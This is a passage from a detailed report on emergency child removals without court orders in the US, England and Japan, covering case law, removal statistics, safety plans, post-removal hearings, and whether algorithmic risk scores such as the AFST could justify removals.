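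The Ninth Circuit's *Wallis v. Spencer* (1999, amended 2000) allows officials to remove a child without a court order only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the child is in imminent danger of serious bodily injury. Officials must first pursue reasonable avenues of investigation, as far as time allows, and the removal must go no further than is reasonably necessary to prevent the injury. The police in *Wallis* acted on a story about a danger to the children on a single day, the equinox. Even if they had been right to believe it, the story did not implicate the mother, so they might have protected the two children by taking them and their mother to a shelter until that day had passed.

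The Ninth Circuit later tightened the test. In *Demaree v. Pederson* (2018), it called for a clear showing of both imminence and "specific, serious physical danger". The Ninth Circuit (2020) repeated that the injury must threaten the child during the time it would take to get a warrant.

Families who prove a removal was unlawful do not always receive damages. Under qualified immunity, an official does not have to pay unless earlier rulings had made clear that such conduct was illegal. The caseworkers in *Tenenbaum* avoided liability this way, although the city did not. In 2024 the Sixth Circuit dismissed claims against Michigan officials over a removal without a warrant because no clearly established law had put them on notice that it was illegal. Such a decision does not mean the removal was lawful. According to Midpage's case summary *Megan Exel v. Nichole Govan*, immunity has also weakened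 *Croft* in practice, since a 2016 Third Circuit decision limited its use against individual officials.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

In a New York case decided in 2026, the agency had removed a child because of a parent's record, which makes the case closely relevant to risk scores. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) suspected a mother of abusing and neglecting her ten other children. When she had a baby in March 2017, the boy went home from the hospital with his father, K.W., whom nobody had accused of anything. ACS automatically investigates when a mother with other children in foster care gives birth. Two caseworkers inspected the home, left the baby there overnight and told K.W. to bring him to their office the next day. When he did, they took the six-day-old boy, citing the mother's history.

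In its petition, the agency said there had not been enough time to get a court order, but it left the space for explaining why blank. ACS got an order later that day, and K.W. did not regain custody for almost three years.

In *K.W. v. The City of New York* (2026), the Second Circuit held that these facts, if true, violated the baby's constitutional rights. Nothing suggested that the caseworkers had learned anything new between the home visit and the removal, and the baby was in virtually no danger in the agency's office. The family court's later order could not justify the removal, because that court had not considered whether there had been time to ask a judge first. The Second Circuit also refused to give the caseworker immunity. It was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it had to accept the father's account as true. The news report *NYC illegally took newborn from father,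 keeping them apart for 3 years* nonetheless presents the illegality as settled.

The mother's history was alarming, and a model trained on past records would probably have rated the baby's risk as high. But ACS had known about that history since before the birth. An agency usually has time to consult a judge about a danger it can see in its own files.

Two appeals courts ruled against officials in 2025. In a Texas case, the Fifth Circuit let a family sue an officer who had taken their daughter from home without a court order or an emergency (Reason, 2025). An earlier opinion in the same case said the parents had received none of the usual protections: "No ex parte court order, no warrant, no notice, no hearing." In a Hawaii case, the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that state workers had violated a mother's rights by removing her daughter when there was no imminent danger of serious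 injury (Civil Beat, 2025).

Georgia's highest court is considering whether a state can lower the standard for removing a child without a hearing. ACLU's *In the Interest of D.B. et al* (2026) describes a mother whose children the state removed without notice or a hearing after another of her children died by suicide. A lower court held that "exceptional" circumstances justify this and took the word to mean little more than unusual. In its brief supporting the mother, the ACLU (2026) argues that federal appeals courts and other states' supreme courts require an actual emergency. The Georgia court has heard arguments, and some judges seemed skeptical, according to NCCPR (2026), which shares the ACLU's view. If the court accepts the lower standard, officials could more easily cite a high score to justify a removal, since a score in the top 5 percent is by definition unusual.

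### Who may act without an order

State laws differ on who may remove a child in an emergency and how soon a court must become involved. England, by comparison, gives most of this emergency power to the police.

| Place | Who may take a child without an order | Required danger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Police, authorized court officers, doctors and hospital directors | Injury, illness or imminent danger that makes removal necessary; for hospitals, an immediate need for protection | 24 hours without an order; hearing within 72 hours |
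| New York | Police and designated agency staff | Imminent danger to life or health, with no time to get an order | Petition by the next court day; hearing by the next court day after filing |
| California | Police and agency social workers | Immediate danger of abuse, an immediate threat from the child's surroundings or an urgent medical need | Petition within 48 hours, not counting days when courts are closed; hearing by the next court day after filing |
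| England | Police | Likely significant harm | 72 hours |

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Child Protective Services Law* sets the state's limits and requires every court to have a judge available day and night to decide whether custody may continue past 24 hours. County caseworkers need a judge's authorization, so the people in Allegheny County who can act without an order are mainly police officers and hospital doctors, who have no access to the AFST score.

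New York lets caseworkers as well as police remove a child without a court order, under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Emergency removal without court order*. A flowchart in ACS's *Legal Issues* (2020) makes this the last resort. Staff must first ask whether other safety measures would work, whether the parent will consent in writing, and whether there is time for a hearing or to get an order before filing a case. In *Nicholson v. Scoppetta*, which concerned mothers who had lost their children after being assaulted by a partner, New York's highest court wrote that "it must be a rare circumstance" in which the danger is too urgent for any of these steps. A later federal ruling, also called *Nicholson v. Scoppetta*, quotes the passage.

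New York's deadlines count court days, so a weekend can lengthen them. If a caseworker takes a child on a Friday evening, the agency can file its petition on Monday and the hearing can take place on Tuesday. In California, under the Welfare and Institutions Code, a child taken on Friday evening could wait until the middle of the following week for a hearing. Hawaii allows three days for filing a petition and another two business days for the hearing, according to Civil Beat's *You Need a Warrant* (2022).

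Court hours can also affect the decision to remove. The Fifth Circuit recounts a Texas case in which caseworkers spent several hours rejecting relatives and friends whom a mother proposed as temporary caregivers, then took her son without an order "because it was a Sunday". That reason had nothing to do with how much danger the boy was in. Pennsylvania reduces this problem by requiring a judge to be on call at all times, although this cannot help when a child would be hurt within minutes.

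In England, the Children Act 1989 lets the police keep a child in protection for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. Social workers generally need a court order or the parents' agreement to remove a child. But if a parent threatens immediate violence, a social worker may lawfully step in and, according to Child Protection Resource's *Taking your child away ‘in the interim’*, would be legally expected to.

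Only a court can make an emergency protection order, which lasts up to eight days and which the court can extend once by up to seven more. Local authorities can also ask for an urgent hearing on an interim care order, which covers the period before a final decision. The report *Newborn babies in urgent care proceedings in England and Wales* classes a hearing as short-notice if it takes place less than seven days after the application.

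England's test for police protection covers more distant harm than the American tests do, because the harm need only be likely. A two-year forecast would fit that wording better than it fits "imminent danger". But the officer must have reasonable cause to believe that the particular child is likely to be harmed, and English judges have required imminent danger before granting an emergency protection order.

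### How often removals come before a court order

Emergency removals are routine in New York City. ACS carried out roughly 1,400 to 1,500 a year from 2021 to 2025, about half of all its removals, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Archer v. NYC* (2026), a proposed class action that cites the agency's own reports. In 2025, ACS removed 1,397 children this way. An independent report, the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2026* (2026), gives a similar figure of around 1,400 a year and counts 3,072 foster care admissions in 2024, which implies a share of about 46 percent. WNYC's *Family Separations in Our Midst* reported that the city had used emergency powers for nearly half of 3,633 removals in an earlier year.

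ACS says that it considers an emergency removal only after ruling out every other option, and that more than 97 percent of its child protection cases involve no removal. The criticism is about how often the agency goes to court first when it does remove a child, which the 97 percent figure does not measure.

The lawsuit also states that in more than 25 percent of emergency removals, the judge at the first hearing finds no legal justification for keeping the child in custody. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 350 children a year. Some of these removals may still have been lawful, because a relative may have come forward or a violent partner may have moved out before the hearing. A judge may also keep a child in custody without finding that there was no time to ask a court before the removal.

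The complaint is less reliable on race. It claims that over 90 percent of the children in emergency removals are Black or Hispanic, but its figures for 2025 (1,131 of 1,397) come to 81 percent. The higher figure may leave out children whose race the agency did not record.

Figures from other states are less complete, but they also suggest that emergency removals are common. In Minnesota, only courts and the police can remove a child without a parent's consent. The official review *Child Protection Removals and Reunifications* found that over half of placements there begin with an emergency hold by police. Civil Beat's investigation found that Hawaii almost never sought court orders before removing children. In Georgia, Emory University's Barton Center examined 90 removal requests and found that the agency had classed every one as an emergency and that judges had considered them all ex parte,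 without hearing from the parents.

*The Imprint, Analysis of Emergency Removals*, a notice from a national council of family court judges (NCJFCJ), summarizes a news investigation that found most children enter foster care through emergency removals, before their parents get a hearing. The Marshall Project's *The Hidden Trauma of Short Stays in Foster Care* (2020) found that nearly 17,000 children a year went home within 10 days of entering care. Some of those short stays may have protected a child during a real but brief danger, such as a parent's arrest. In others, officials reviewed the evidence and found it did not support the removal.

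In England, Wokingham Borough Council, a local authority west of London, removed children under emergency protection orders only four times in 2023 and three times in 2024. These figures are not comparable with the New York figures because a court approved each order beforehand. They also exclude children whom the police took into protection.

Requiring an order might reduce removals as well as delay them. Civil Beat reports that in some places fewer children entered foster care after warrants were required. It also quotes the family defense lawyer Diane Redleaf as saying that judges are reluctant to order a removal but find it "much easier" to ratify one that has already happened.

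### Whether a risk score could justify an emergency removal

None of these rulings concerned a risk score, so a court asked to accept one as grounds for an emergency removal would have to apply the ordinary standards. The Colorado model gives the most favorable case for the score. It predicted that a child with the top score of 20 had a 48 percent chance of entering foster care within two years, and so a 52 percent chance of not entering it. If the risk were the same every day, the chance over shorter periods would be:

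one month: 1 − 0.52^(1/24) ≈ 2.7 percent

one day: 1 − 0.52^(1/730) ≈ 0.09 percent

four hours: 1 − 0.52^(1/4,380) ≈ 0.015 percent

The daily chance is about one in 1,100. If a caseworker could get a court order in four hours, the relevant chance is the one over those four hours, about one in 6,700. The chance for a child with a score of 1 is more than 100 times lower, so the score separates children very well. But two children's risks can differ greatly and both still be low on any given day.

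Assuming a constant rate is unrealistic because removals cluster in the weeks after a referral. If half of the predicted removals happened in the first 90 days, the daily chance of removal during that time would average about 0.3 percent, or one in 330. Part of this early peak would exist only because an investigator was visiting the family, so it does not mean that the child is in greater danger during those weeks.

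These figures are also chances of removal, not injury, and many removals result from neglect that threatens no immediate physical harm. Citing the score as grounds for removal would be circular, since the agency would be arguing that it should take this child because courts have often let it take similar children.

A more accurate model would not solve the problem. Even if a model could predict with certainty that a child would suffer a serious injury within two years, officials would not know whether it would happen tonight or in 18 months. If it were 18 months away, they would have time to go to court, offer help or find a relative. The Ninth Circuit's test also requires a specific injury, so that officials can limit their intervention to preventing it. A score does not identify the injury, who might cause it or when it might happen, whereas the officers in *Wallis* at least had an alleged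 culprit and a date.

A score also cannot easily provide the corroboration that *Croft* requires for an anonymous call. Versions of the AFST that use the type of allegation already reflect the call, so a caseworker who cited such a score as support for the allegation would be using the same evidence twice.

Someone who wanted investigators to have the score could make a more modest argument, that it should help them interpret what they see. The same evidence means more in a family where danger was already more likely. In terms of odds:

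odds of danger after the visit = odds before the visit × strength of the new evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caseworker finds a bruise with a doubtful explanation, and that such bruises are ten times as common among children in immediate danger as among other children. If 1 percent of low-scoring children are in immediate danger, the bruise raises a low-scoring child's chance to about 9 percent. If 5 percent of high-scoring children are in immediate danger, the same bruise raises a high-scoring child's chance to about 34 percent. A caseworker who ignored the score would miss information about how likely the child is to be in immediate danger.

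Courts allow officials to consider a family's history. In an Arizona case, caseworkers had removed children from a squalid home. The father had previously been accused of throwing a shoe at one daughter, and the agency had recently heard that he had molested another for ten years. The mother had an order of protection against him, but nobody had served it. The Ninth Circuit (2024) counted this as specific evidence that he could return to the home, and held that an earlier ruling had not given the caseworkers fair warning that such a removal was unlawful.

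The argument is mathematically sound, but it depends on knowing how many high-scoring children are in immediate danger. The developers have published rates of removal over two years, and that number cannot be calculated from them. Investigators can also usually read the records behind the score, so a caseworker who relies on both the records and the score may count a father's earlier violence twice.

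In the Arizona case, the history also helped explain the danger that a particular man could come back and hurt the children, which a caseworker could tell a judge. A score combines such facts with others, such as a mother's education or an old stay in jail, without showing which of them bear on the immediate danger.

The hotline also calculates the score before an investigator first visits the family, often days before. If an agency cited the score as evidence of urgent danger, the parents' lawyer could ask why nobody had used that time to seek a court order. After *K.W.*, this would be a strong objection in New York. A score would be more useful for deciding which families to visit first, because an early visit can uncover an emergency that records could not reveal.

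### Separations that avoid court altogether

Agencies can also separate families by agreement. Under a safety plan, a parent accepts conditions while the agency investigates, and these may include moving out or sending the child to live with a relative. Many parents agree because a caseworker has told them the agency will otherwise take the child. In *America's Hidden Foster Care System* (2020), the law professor Josh Gupta-Kagan estimated that American agencies induce parents to transfer custody to relatives this way tens or even hundreds of thousands of times a year. He calls the practice hidden foster care because the agency files no petition, so no judge reviews the separation, and the child usually does not appear in foster care statistics.

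A safety plan can be better for a child than foster care with strangers. The child may stay with a grandmother and see the parents every day, and the family may avoid months in court. But parents usually sign the plan without a lawyer, and it may have no clear end date.

Courts disagree on whether such consent is voluntary. In *Croft*, the county argued that the father had chosen to leave home. The Third Circuit rejected that argument. It called the threat to put his daughter in foster care "blatantly coercive" and saw no rational distinction between removing a child and forcing a parent to leave.

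The Seventh Circuit took the opposite view of Illinois's safety plans in *Dupuy v. Samuels* (2006). It compared a plan to the settlement of a lawsuit, in which each side gives something up to avoid a worse result. The court reasoned that offering a plan gives parents an additional option, and that threatening to use a lawful power is not coercion. It concluded that parents had no right to a hearing before accepting a plan because the plans were voluntary.

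The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Seventh Circuit's reasoning holds only if the agency could lawfully do what it threatens, and the caseworker in *Croft* had no reasonable grounds to take the child. But a parent at home cannot tell whether the agency could lawfully carry out its threat. The comparison to a settlement is also weak here, because people who settle a lawsuit can usually consult a lawyer and know roughly what evidence the other side has.

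State law can provide some protection once children enter foster care. In *In re Interest of R. B* (2018), children were living with their grandmother under a safety plan when the agency filed what it called a non-emergency petition. The Georgia court found that officials had not followed the legal requirements for removing custody, including notifying the mother and holding a preliminary hearing within 72 hours of the children's placement in foster care.

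A risk score could have more influence on a safety plan than on an emergency removal. In Los Angeles and Northampton County, supervisors see scores or alerts based on them during an investigation. A supervisor worried by a high score but lacking evidence of imminent danger would have trouble defending a removal to a judge. The supervisor could still press the parents to accept a safety plan, and if they agreed, nobody outside the agency would ask what evidence it had.

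These separations also affect how developers measure a model's accuracy. The AFST's developers counted court-ordered placements as removals, so a child who went to live with an aunt under a safety plan would appear in their data as never removed.

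## Court hearings after a removal

A separation arranged through a safety plan does not go before a court. If a Pennsylvania agency instead takes a child into custody in an emergency, *Rule 1242* of the Pennsylvania Code requires a court to hold a post-removal hearing within 72 hours, and no one may waive the hearing.

Before the hearing, a caseworker in many counties telephones a judge for a verbal order while the police or a hospital holds the child, according to the Office of Children and Families in the Courts' *Entry into the Dependency Court System*. The judge hears only the agency's account on that call. The hearing is usually the parents' first chance to answer it in front of a judge.

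### The first hearing in Pennsylvania

A judge or a court-appointed hearing officer presides. *Section 6332* of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes requires reasonable notice to the parents if officials can find them, and the notice may be oral. With so little time, some parents will miss the hearing. If a parent was not notified and did not attend, they can submit a sworn statement, and the court must then hold another hearing within 72 hours (Justia, *Rule 1243*). The court must release the child at that rehearing unless it finds that the law requires custody (FindLaw, *§ 6332. Informal hearing*).

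The court begins the hearing by making sure that everyone has a copy of the agency's application and knows about the right to a lawyer. A parent who first learns of that right in the courtroom has had no time to prepare with a lawyer.

The court may consider any helpful evidence, including reports that would be inadmissible at the later trial. For example, a caseworker can repeat what a neighbor said without bringing the neighbor to court. The parents' and child's lawyers may examine and dispute the agency's written reports. The rule is broad enough to admit a risk score, but Allegheny County's own restriction keeps the AFST score from the judge.

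The court must then decide whether the facts support the application and whether staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare. It also considers whether the agency made reasonable efforts to prevent the placement, whether it looked for relatives, and whether any less restrictive arrangement would meet the child's needs. If the agency offered the family no help because of the emergency, the court can find the lack of help reasonable. A December 2025 text of the rule keeps the same tests (Pennsylvania Courts, 2025).

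As in *K.W.*, a judge can keep a child in custody without deciding whether officials had time to seek a court order before the removal, because the hearing is mostly about where the child should live now.

If the agency fails to make its case, the child goes home. Otherwise, the court can order a temporary placement, set conditions for anyone involved, arrange visits, and authorize medical or other evaluations without the parents' consent.

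The judge records the result on a standard form. The version that Pennsylvania Courts (2025) published in June lets the judge find that there is insufficient evidence that returning home would be against the child's interests. Agencies have a financial reason to want the opposite finding, because the federal government reimburses part of the cost of foster care for eligible children only if the first court order approving the removal contains a finding that staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare.

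### First hearings in other states

Most states require the first hearing within one to three working days of the removal, according to Oregon Courts' *Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, a guide for judges. The main question at the hearing, according to the guide, is whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to remove the child or continue custody. The wording of this test varies between state statutes.

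| State | Hearing after a removal without an order | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Within 72 hours | Sufficient facts, and no less restrictive placement that would meet the child's needs |
| New York | By the next court day after the agency files its petition | Custody is necessary to avoid imminent risk to the child's life or health |
| California | By the next court day after the agency files its petition | An apparent case of abuse or neglect, and a danger at home that only custody can prevent |
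| Texas | By the next working day, possibly without the parents; a full hearing within 14 days | Enough evidence of danger to satisfy a person of ordinary prudence and caution |

New York parents who have not had a full hearing can ask for the child's return at any time, and the court must normally hear them within three court days. New York's highest court requires judges to weigh the danger at home against the harm the removal would do. In Texas, parents may wait two weeks for a full hearing, but they and their lawyers have longer to find witnesses and records. A faster hearing shortens a mistaken separation if the judge notices the mistake, but it also makes the mistake harder to notice because the parents have had less time with the case than the agency has.

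### Why the law lets the hearing come second

American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by applying a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The government had stopped George Eldridge's payments and offered him a hearing afterward. The Court weighed Eldridge's interest in the money against the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings. It also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much an earlier hearing would help. It decided the later hearing was enough.

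In a child's removal, the private interest is much greater because the parents and child could lose their life together. The risk of a mistake is also considerable when a caseworker has heard mainly from an accuser, and a judge who questioned the caseworker first might catch it. The law therefore ordinarily requires a hearing before the removal. In an emergency, the government's interest in protecting the child outweighs these concerns because the child could suffer serious harm before a hearing. The emergency justifies acting without a hearing only until a court can act, so one must follow promptly.

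*Mathews* does not specify how much weight each factor should get, and removing a child differs from cutting disability benefits in two ways. Eldridge would have received his missed payments if he had won his hearing, but a court cannot restore the time a family spent apart. The Supreme Court also relied on disability decisions resting largely on routine medical reports. Removals often depend on whether a parent, a child or an anonymous caller is telling the truth, which a judge can assess much better by hearing from people than by reading a file. Both differences are reasons to require a faster and more thorough hearing after a removal than after a cut in benefits.

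### Later hearings and standards of proof

In Pennsylvania, the main trial follows soon after the first hearing. The court has ten days from the filing of the petition to hold it if the agency has removed the child, and up to 45 days if the child is still at home, according to the Office of Children and Families in the Courts' *Adjudication Hearing* (2025). The court decides whether the child is "dependent", which usually means without proper parental care or control. That ground does not apply if a parent living elsewhere is ready, willing and able to provide adequate care.

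The agency must now prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt." Evidence that the court accepted at the first hearing may not be admissible at this one.

If the court finds the child dependent, it decides whether the agency's plan is suitable and then reviews the plan periodically. Dauphin County's *Juvenile Court Services* describes reviews at least every three months until the child is no longer dependent. The longer the child is in care, the more these reviews shift from the events that led to the removal to the parents' progress with the plan.

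Other states require less proof at the main trial. New York agencies have to show only that abuse or neglect is more likely than not. California uses that standard for the abuse or neglect itself but requires clear and convincing evidence to take the child from a parent's home after the trial.

The standards of proof become uniform when a state seeks to terminate parental rights. *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned a New York couple whose three children Ulster County had removed in the early 1970s. State law allowed a judge to end the couple's rights if permanent neglect was more likely than not. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence. For most Native American children, federal law requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

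The Court used the *Mathews* test and concentrated on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A simple formula expresses the idea. Let A be the harm done by wrongly ruling against the parents and B the harm done by wrongly ruling for them. A judge who wants to do the least harm on average should rule against the parents only if the probability that the agency is right is greater than

A / (A + B)

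If wrongly ruling against the parents is as bad as wrongly ruling for them, the threshold is 50 percent, the "more likely than not" standard. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The Court did not attach numbers to its standard, but it also compared the harm of the two mistakes. It considered wrongly ending the parents' rights worse because that destroys a family, while a wrongful refusal to end them usually leaves the child in foster care longer.

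The Court also thought termination hearings were especially prone to error, because New York's vague legal standards left room for a judge's personal values and the state had far more money, lawyers and experts than most parents it brought to court. Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, objected that the majority had judged one part of New York's procedure without considering the protections in the rest of it. He also thought a mistake in the parents' favor could harm the child as much as a mistake against them, by denying the child a stable home.

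At the first hearing, the same formula gives a much lower threshold. Keeping a child in custody for another ten days may seem a small harm to a judge who fears the child will be badly injured at home. If the judge considers a mistaken return nine times as bad as keeping the child unnecessarily, the threshold is 10 percent, so a careful judge could keep many children in custody who turn out not to have needed protection. The threshold rises if the next hearing is months away or if the judge thinks even a brief separation does serious harm.

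### What a low return rate means

Judges in New York City undo more than a quarter of emergency removals at the first hearing, according to the Legal Aid Society, whose figure is the best available. Court review after a removal therefore ends many separations, but with so many removals rejected, city officials have reason to ask why staff did not seek a court order first.

A lower rate elsewhere would be harder to interpret. If judges rarely return a child by mistake, then approximately

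share returned = share of removals that were unsound × share of those that judges detect

The share of removed children whom judges send home does not show how many removals were unsound. If judges send home 5 of every 100 children, there may have been only five unsound removals, all of which the judges caught, or there may have been 50, of which they caught one in ten.

A reversal rate also depends on which cases it includes. In *Mathews*, the parties argued over how often the government reversed its own decisions to stop disability benefits, and the rate was 3.3 percent or 58.6 percent depending on which decisions they counted. The Supreme Court warned that such statistics alone rarely measure a procedure's fairness. A child protection agency that returns the children in its weakest cases before the hearing will have a low return rate in court even if it makes many mistakes.

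Judges also have reasons to be reluctant to send a child home that are unrelated to the strength of the case. The decision may become a public scandal if the child is then badly hurt, whereas hardly anyone outside the family will know if a judge keeps a child in care who would have been safe at home.

Some courts assign cases to judges by rotation, which could help researchers tell whether children stay in custody because the removals were sound or because judges are reluctant to send children home. In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases, and one sends 250 children home while the other sends 100. If the two groups of children later suffer equal numbers of serious injuries, the stricter judge has probably kept about 150 more children in custody without making them safer. If more children are hurt in the first judge's cases, some of the stricter judge's caution was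 justified. Such a study would need many thousands of cases because serious injuries are rare. It would also have to use hospital records as well as new referrals, because placement itself reduces referrals.

Researchers could use trial outcomes in Pennsylvania to check whether judges accept weak cases at the first hearing. Little usually changes in a family between that hearing and the trial about ten days later. If courts dismissed many petitions at trial on facts already known at the first hearing, judges were probably accepting weak cases. Some dismissals would reflect only the stricter standard of proof at trial, so researchers would have to read the files. They would also need to count the children whom agencies returned before any hearing.

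It would also help to know how long hearings last and what they cover. A judge who questions a caseworker for an hour before upholding a removal has reviewed it more thoroughly than one who approves it in five minutes. The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges recommends setting aside an hour for a first hearing. Pennsylvania's rule sets no minimum length and requires a recording only if someone requests one or the court orders it. Otherwise the court keeps full minutes, which could still show researchers who attended and what evidence the agency presented.

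### What a better lawyer changes

The Supreme Court held in *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981) that poor parents do not always have a constitutional right to a free lawyer, even when the state is trying to end their parental rights. Gerber, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of an interdisciplinary approach to parental representation in child welfare*, counted 39 states where state law gives all parents in child protection cases a right to counsel. Many jurisdictions with such a right lacked steady funding for it.

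Parents in New York have had a right to a lawyer since 1972, so Gerber and colleagues compared two kinds of lawyer rather than parents with and without one. Some parents in New York City had panel attorneys, experienced solo practitioners whom the court paid $75 an hour, usually up to $4,400 a case. Others had lawyers from nonprofit offices that the city had hired from 2007 onward, where social workers and parent advocates were part of the legal team. The social workers and advocates went with parents to agency meetings, helped them find services and argued against requirements that a parent did not need or could not meet.

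The study covered 18,288 children in 9,582 families and matched cases with similar recorded characteristics. Children whose parents had the nonprofit teams were just as likely to enter foster care as other children in the study, but those who entered spent an average of 118 fewer days in care over the four years after the agency filed its case. OPEN MINDS's *Interdisciplinary Legal Representation For Parents Involved In Abuse Or Neglect Cases* (2019) gives the averages as 658 and 776 days, a reduction of about 15 percent. Later confirmed maltreatment was no more common among children whose parents had the nonprofit teams.

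The last result suggests that some of the foster care in the comparison group was avoidable. The courts had repeatedly reviewed those children's cases, yet similar children left care months earlier with no measurable loss of safety. Not all of the children who left earlier went back to their parents, because the teams also sped up guardianship, in which a relative or other adult takes long-term responsibility for the child.

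The study offers less support for the idea that better lawyers correct mistakes at the first hearing. If the teams had prevented many placements, entry into foster care should have fallen. But if the agency removes a child on Friday and a judge sends the child home on Tuesday, that child may still count as having entered care, so the measure could miss some quick returns. The matching also cannot account for differences missing from the records.

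Gerber and colleagues also reviewed earlier research. In about 500 cases from California and Colorado, families were more likely to reunite when the mother's lawyer attended the early hearings. Mothers whose lawyers attended may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly they sought help. A study of 12,104 children in Washington State found that a program with smaller caseloads and better-paid lawyers brought children home about a month sooner and led to adoption or guardianship about a year sooner. The program changed many things at once, including training and access to experts.

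In New York, the less experienced lawyers with more support got children out of care faster than panel attorneys did. This is evidence against the argument, made by supporters of panel attorneys, that courtroom experience matters more than social work and that most parents do not need a whole team. *Understanding the effects of an interdisciplinary approach to parental representation* (Gerber, Guggenheim and colleagues, 2020) is a follow-up study based on interviews with 42 professionals and 17 parents about how the teams work. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship, asks whether other states would have to copy the whole model or could get similar results from a cheaper improvement. New York's panel attorneys were already well qualified, so a state with worse representation might gain more from a smaller change.

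### The Philadelphia report

In 2019, mothers told the Philadelphia City Council that the city's Department of Human Services had removed children based on false court orders or anonymous allegations, had not documented its reasons, and had faced little opposition from parents' lawyers in Family Court. The council appointed a nine-member committee, whose report, *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022), concluded that the mothers' accounts were right and that dealings between the department and the Family Court lacked transparency.

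The committee relied heavily on people who had come forward with complaints, so its report is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. The committee also attributes unnecessary cases partly to a lack of discretion over which referrals to investigate, which is an overstatement because Pennsylvania law lets counties screen out GPS referrals.

In 2017, Philadelphia removed 8.5 of every 1,000 children, according to the committee, three times New York City's rate and four times Chicago's. Greater poverty in Philadelphia may explain part of the difference. Philadelphia parents had the same right to a hearing within 72 hours as other Pennsylvanians. If the city was removing many children unnecessarily, the hearings did not prevent it from having the highest removal rate of any major American city.

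The number of young people in foster care fell about 29 percent from 2017 to 2022, according to the local news site Billy Penn (2022), although the city's removal rate was still twice that of New York or Chicago. The rule on first hearings changed little over those years, so the fall was probably due more to what the agency did before and after the hearing than to the hearing itself.

The committee acknowledged that the system also makes the opposite mistake of returning children to dangerous homes. It cited a case in which a city contractor returned three girls to a father who sexually abused them. A court that sent more children home without better evidence might keep fewer children from their families unnecessarily but return more to dangerous homes.

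A few weeks after the report, councilmembers questioned the head of the city's child welfare system (WHYY, *After scathing report on Philly's child welfare system, DHS head describes efforts*). Three years later, advocates told Billy Penn (2025) that the city still needed to carry out the committee's more than three dozen recommendations. By then, Cindy Bass, who had co-chaired the committee, had proposed reconvening it.

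### Japan's new judicial review

Japan added court review to its custody system in stages. A 2017 reform required a family court's approval to extend temporary custody beyond the usual two months against the parents' wishes (Nagano, 2024). Child guidance centers still needed no court approval within those two months, which a United Nations committee on children's rights criticized, according to a summary by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2022). Shikanai and Suzuki (2025), who work at a center in Miyagi Prefecture, point out that Japanese courts had also faulted centers for careless investigation and for letting custody go on too long.

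Since June 1, 2025, a center in Japan has needed a judge's approval for contested custody. According to a circular from the Hiroshima Prefectural Police (2026), the center must apply either before it takes the child or within seven days, counting the day custody begins, so it can hold a child for most of a week before asking a judge. It need not apply if the parents consent, nobody holds parental authority, or it releases the child within the seven days.

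The judge decides whether a legal ground for custody exists, such as suspected abuse, and whether custody is necessary. A report from the police to the center counts as a legal ground, so in those cases the judge decides only whether custody is necessary. If the judge refuses, the center must release the child promptly. But if the center expects release to lead to serious harm, it has three days to challenge the refusal and may keep the child until the court rules. The circular describes no hearing for the parents and no equivalent way for them to challenge the decision.

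In the first six months, centers made 2,780 requests and judges approved 99 percent of them, according to preliminary government figures in the *Saitama Shimbun* (2026). An expert told the newspaper that some people consider the review a formality and that it has added to the centers' workload.

Japan's 99 percent approval rate is high compared with New York City's first hearings, but the two courts see different cases, so the rate does not by itself show that Japanese judges approve custody without scrutiny. New York judges review emergency removals within days, and parents can contest them in court. Japanese judges never see cases in which the center releases the child in the first week. A Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare survey (2023) of custody before the reform found that 27 percent of cases ended within seven days. Of the cases that continued, all the parents had consented in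 83 percent, and in 11 percent none had consented or the center could not reach them.

The review may therefore affect a center's decisions before any judge rules. Staff now have a week to write down why custody is necessary and gather evidence for it, and the center where Shikanai and Suzuki work formed a special team for the task. A center that cannot make its case may send the child home instead of applying. Or it may press the parents harder to consent, which would avoid the judge's review without making the custody better justified.

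In Japan's older review of custody beyond two months, the refusal rate does not include cases that the centers withdrew. Courts disposed of 705 such cases in 2025, according to the Supreme Court of Japan (2026). They approved 592 and refused six, and the centers withdrew 106, or 15 percent. Some of those children may have gone home because the center doubted its case. In other cases, the parents may have agreed to continued custody, or the center may have found another arrangement. The court's figures do not separate these reasons.

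The new review will be easier to judge once the government publishes data on the first week of custody. If the share of children released within seven days has risen well above 27 percent and those children are no more likely to come to harm, the deadline is probably ending unnecessary custody in cases that the approval rate doesn't count. If releases have not increased and more parents are consenting, the review may mainly have changed how centers obtain consent.

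## How far a removal can be undone

When a judge sends a child home at the first hearing, the judge legally reverses the removal, and the parents regain custody. But the child has already spent days away from home, often with strangers, and no court can undo that. If the case instead ends in the termination of parental rights, the legal removal becomes close to final.

Courts vary in how often they reverse emergency removals early. New York City judges reverse more than a quarter of them at the first hearing. In Sweden, local authorities take the child into emergency care in 80 percent of the contested cases that reach court. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) reports that judges end that care before ruling on the full petition in only 0.6 percent of cases, usually because of an administrative error. They later refuse about 11 percent of the petitions, so more children go home than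 the 0.6 percent figure suggests.

A removal also stays in the agency's records after a judge reverses it. Because Version 2 of the AFST counts recent foster care placements, even a reversed removal could raise the family's score at the next call.

### Short stays

Nearly 17,000 children a year go home within 10 days of being removed, according to The Marshall Project. Vivek Sankaran and Christopher Church, two lawyers who studied stays of less than 30 days, argue that a quick return raises the question of whether the child needed to be removed at all, although the danger at home may have passed.

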